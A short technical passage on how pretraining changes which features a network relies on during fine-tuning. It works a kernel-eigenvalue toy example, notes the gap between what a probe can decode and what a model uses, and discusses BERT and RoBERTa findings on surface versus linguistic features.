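Pretraining gives a network hidden layers that already compute some features. In the four-point example, with inputs (2a, b), suppose that pretraining has produced a hidden unit with the output c·ab, and that a new linear output layer receives 2a, b and c·ab. The eigenvalues of the linear kernel are then 16 for a, 4 for b and 4c² for ab. If the output layer starts from zero weights and trains on (2, 1) and (−2, 1), where a and ab agree, its output at the conflicting input (2, −1) is proportional to

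4 − c²

The network therefore follows a if c is below 2, and ab if c is above 2. Pretraining can turn the least available feature into the most available one, even though the input and the program for ab have not changed. But having the unit is not enough, because with c = 1 a probe could decode ab perfectly and the new output layer would still follow a.

Fine-tuned BERT, which relied on word overlap, had a similar gap between what a probe could decode and what the model used. More pretraining may narrow this gap. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that RoBERTa acquires a preference for linguistic generalisations over surface ones, but only "eventually". On this account, extra pretraining affects both whether the model represents grammar and which kind of feature it tends to use when it learns a new task.

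Pretraining can also make a feature easier to learn by supplying its components, as Donoway and colleagues' results with related skills suggest. A score from an untrained copy of the same architecture would miss such effects. To predict which features a fine-tuned model will rely on, an experimenter should measure their availability in the pretrained model immediately before fine-tuning, and again if the pretraining changes.
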